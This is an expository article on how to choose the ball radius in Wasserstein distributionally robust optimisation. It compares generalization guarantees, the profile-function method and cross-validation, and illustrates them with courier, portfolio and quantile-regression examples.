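*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, by Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, proves a guarantee without the remainder. The theorem uses the Wasserstein distance of order 2 and assumes that X lies in a compact convex set, with P away from the set's boundary. The losses must be bounded and twice differentiable, with derivatives that vary smoothly. Their average squared gradients under P must also stay above a single positive number across the whole family. Another condition concerns how each loss behaves near its maximum, but it is unnecessary if the radius is small enough.

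If the radius is at least a constant times n^(−1/2) and not too large, then with probability at least 1 − α,

R(θ, P) ≤ R_ε(θ) for every θ in the family

The proof starts from the dual form of the worst-case risk, which is the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λε² plus a sample average that depends on λ. Replacing this average by its expectation under P introduces an error of order n^(−1/2). The optimal λ is at least of order 1/ε, so the error has the same effect as reducing ε² by at most ε × ε_n, where ε_n is of order n^(−1/2). The worst-case risk around the sample is therefore at least the worst-case risk around P with squared radius ε(ε − ε_n), which is at least R(θ, P) whenever ε ≥ ε_n.

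The same argument shows that the bound also holds for the risk R(θ, Q) under a shifted distribution Q if W_2(P, Q)² is at most ε(ε − ε_n). For a large shift, the radius therefore needs to exceed W_2(P, Q) by only about ε_n/2, but the size of the shift remains an assumption. The worst-case risk around the sample is also at most the worst-case risk around P with squared radius ε(ε + ε_n), which limits how pessimistic it can be.

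The gradient condition is essential. Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and the loss is sin²(πx/2), which is flat at both points but rises from 0 to 1 between them. An order-2 ball of radius ε raises the average loss by at most 2.5ε². With 1,000 observations and ε = 0.031, the increase is at most 0.0024, while the sampling error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.016. The bound therefore fails in at least 43% of samples. With any radius proportional to n^(−1/2), the failure rate approaches 50% as n grows. For this loss, the order-2 radius can't shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

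### Losses with kinks

The courier's loss has a kink at the promised time, so it doesn't meet the smoothness condition. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) requires only continuous losses and allows any continuous transport cost that is zero only when mass stays in place. The data must still lie in a compact set, and the family of losses must not be too rich. A family with finitely many parameters in a bounded set meets this last condition if the loss changes at a limited rate in both θ and x.

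They also require a positive critical radius. Each decision has an average transport cost for moving all of P's mass to the outcomes where its loss is highest, and the critical radius is the smallest of these costs over all decisions. At any larger radius, the worst-case risk of at least one decision is its maximum loss, whatever the data.

Suppose no delivery can take more than 15 days and P equals the courier's first sample. For a promise of 6 days, moving all mass to 15 days gives a distribution at an order-1 Wasserstein distance of 10 days from P. But a promise of 15 days has the same loss for every delivery time, so no mass has to move and the critical radius of the whole family is zero. The courier can treat this riskless promise separately, but promises just below 15 days still make the constants in the theorem very large.

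Under the paper's assumptions, the worst-case risk bounds the true risk simultaneously for all decisions if the allowed transport cost is above K/√n and n is large enough. At order 2, this limits the squared distance, so the radius is of order n^(−1/4). Le and Malick describe their rate as similar to that of Azizian and colleagues, but the earlier theorem limits the distance itself, so its radius is of order n^(−1/2). The slower rate is a trade-off for weaker assumptions, which allow the loss sin²(πx/2). For one-dimensional data in a known range, an order-2 ball that contains P also has a radius of order n^(−1/4). The new rate improves on the radius needed to contain P only above four dimensions.

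Le and Malick give a formula for K. For the single loss x, with P uniform between 0 and 1, order 1 and 95% confidence, K is about 587 and the theorem applies only beyond about 24 million observations, even with the most favourable value of the constant that depends on P. At that sample size the radius is 0.12, while the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a ball that contains P with a radius of 0.0003. Le and Malick list the constants among the limitations of their work and suggest using the structure of particular models to improve them.

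### The profile-function method

Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy replaced the requirement that the ball contain P with a weaker one, that it contain at least one distribution under which θ*, the best decision under P, is also best. For each θ, their robust Wasserstein profile function gives the smallest squared distance from P_n to a distribution under which the expected derivative of the loss with respect to θ is zero, which is the condition for a minimum.

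In the forecasting problem with squared error, θ is optimal under P′ exactly when it equals the mean of P′. The cheapest way to give the sample a mean of θ is to shift every observation by the same amount, so the profile function is (θ − sample mean)². The ball therefore contains a suitable distribution whenever its radius is at least the error in the sample mean. In large samples, the 95% radius is

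1.96σ/√n

This is the half-width of the classical confidence interval for a mean. For 1,000 uniform values between 0 and 1, it is 0.018, compared with a general order-2 radius of 0.21 for a ball that contains P.

Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, study the set of decisions that are optimal for some distribution in the ball. If the squared radius is η/n and η is large enough, this set contains θ* with asymptotic probability at least 1 − α. They assume an order-2 distance, finite second moments, no restriction on the support, a unique θ* in the interior, and a loss that is smooth and convex in θ. The required η depends on P, so the analyst has to estimate it.

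They also show why n^(−1/2) is the natural rate for shrinking the radius. If the radius shrinks faster, the robust decision behaves like the sample-average minimiser in large samples. If it shrinks more slowly, the robust decision approaches θ* more slowly than n^(−1/2). Gao objects that these results hold only as n grows with the dimension fixed, whereas robust methods are most useful when data are scarce.

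The profile-function method gives a confidence statement about θ*, which is different from a bound on risk. Suppose we forecast an exponentially distributed quantity using the 95% radius above. The squared forecast errors vary so much that, in large samples, the worst-case risk falls below the forecast's true risk about 8% of the time, more than the 5% a 95% bound permits.

### The case for a covering ball

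All these results depend on the loss. If the courier introduces a new compensation scheme after seeing the data, an analyst who used one of these results has to check its assumptions again and may need a new radius. By contrast, a ball that contains P bounds the expected cost of any scheme, including one designed to suit the sample. Most of the results also use constants that depend on P, such as a lower limit on the average squared gradient, which the analyst can't determine from the sample.

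When the data are one-dimensional, requiring the ball to contain the true distribution P adds little to the radius. With 1,000 observations between 0 and 1, the proved covering radius is 0.043, compared with 0.039 in the bound for one fixed loss. For a one-parameter family of losses, Gao's formula gives 0.073, which is larger than the covering radius. The objection to coverage therefore applies mainly to multidimensional data.

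### Choosing a radius in a portfolio problem

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested their method on a simulated portfolio problem, in which an investor divides money among several assets to minimise the average loss plus a multiple of the average loss in the tail. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn distinguish the chosen portfolio's out-of-sample performance from the reliability of the reported bound, which is the probability that the bound is at least the true risk.

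In this problem, the radius affects the decision. If returns can take any value and distances are Euclidean, the order-1 worst case adds a penalty proportional to ε times the Euclidean norm of the portfolio weights. The constant of proportionality is 11 for an investor who gives equal importance to the mean loss and the average of the worst tenth of losses. With ten assets and a radius of one percentage point, the penalty is 11 points for a portfolio with a single asset and 3.5 points for one with equal weights. As the radius grows, the robust portfolio approaches equal weights whatever the data, so a ball large enough to contain the joint distribution of many returns can make the data almost irrelevant.

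A newer simulation, in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026), used 10, 100 and 500 training observations and radii from 0.0001 to 1. Each setting had 500 runs, each with 1,000 test observations. Small to moderate radii gave the best out-of-sample performance, but larger radii gave greater reliability, so the best radius for choosing a portfolio may differ from the best radius for obtaining a trustworthy bound. More data generally improved performance, but only slightly at large radii, where the worst values in the support largely determined the portfolio.

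### Three radii in quantile regression

The courier's best promise is the 0.7 quantile of the delivery time, because the cost of a promise differs from the standard loss for that quantile only by a term that doesn't depend on the promise. If the promise can vary with distance or weather, the problem becomes a quantile regression. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, simulated such a regression at level 0.7 with 30 features and an order-2 ball. They used 10 to 10,000 training observations, 10,000 test observations and 100 trials for each sample size. For radii between 0.001 and 2, they compared

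- the radius chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest
- the radius with the lowest test loss
- the smallest radius whose reported worst-case risk was at least the test loss in 95% of trials.

All three radii shrank roughly like n^(−1/2), a rate that reduces a radius by a factor of about 32 between 10 and 10,000 observations. If the ball had to contain the joint distribution of the 30 features and the outcome, its radius would shrink like n^(−1/31), a reduction of only 20% over the same range. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a risk bound can be useful even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. But the third radius isn't available in practice, because finding it requires new samples from the true distribution. It is also imprecise, because with only 100 trials, a bound that holds 90%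 of the time would pass the 95% test about 6% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a finite-sample guarantee that holds for every linear predictor at once, assuming only a finite moment of some order above 2. The radius shrinks at the right rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, but its constant is very large. With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, the radius in this example is above 47 even without the term that depends on the tails of P, while the largest radius in the simulation was 2.

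In another experiment, a radius of n^(−1/2), with no constant from a theorem, was enough to improve decisions. The task was to estimate the 0.9 quantile from 50 observations with 30 features. The true intercept was 6.4. Ordinary quantile regression gave 3.2 on average, a version with a matching penalty gave 4.4, and the robust method with order 2 gave 7.2. The robust method had the lower test loss because, at this quantile, the loss weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size.

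### What cross-validation leaves out

Cross-validation selects a radius for its average performance on held-out data. Long and colleagues note that a radius chosen by such a heuristic doesn't have the coverage guarantee, so the reported worst-case risk is no longer a confidence bound.

In the courier's original problem, which has no upper limit on delivery times, the order-1 radius never changes the best promise, so all radii get the same cross-validation score. Yet the reported worst-case cost of a 6-day promise rises from €2.40 at radius 0 to €4.40 at radius 2, and cross-validation can't show which of these figures bounds the true cost. It also can't detect a shift away from P, because all the held-out data come from P.

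An analyst can recover a risk guarantee by holding out data that are not used to choose the radius or the decision. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average loss on 1,000 held-out observations plus 0.039 is a 95% upper bound on the risk under P, in any dimension and for any method of choosing the radius. This bound covers only the chosen decision, and the held-out data cannot be used for training. If the analyst also uses these data to choose among the 38 radii in the quantile-regression experiment, the amount added rises to 0.058.
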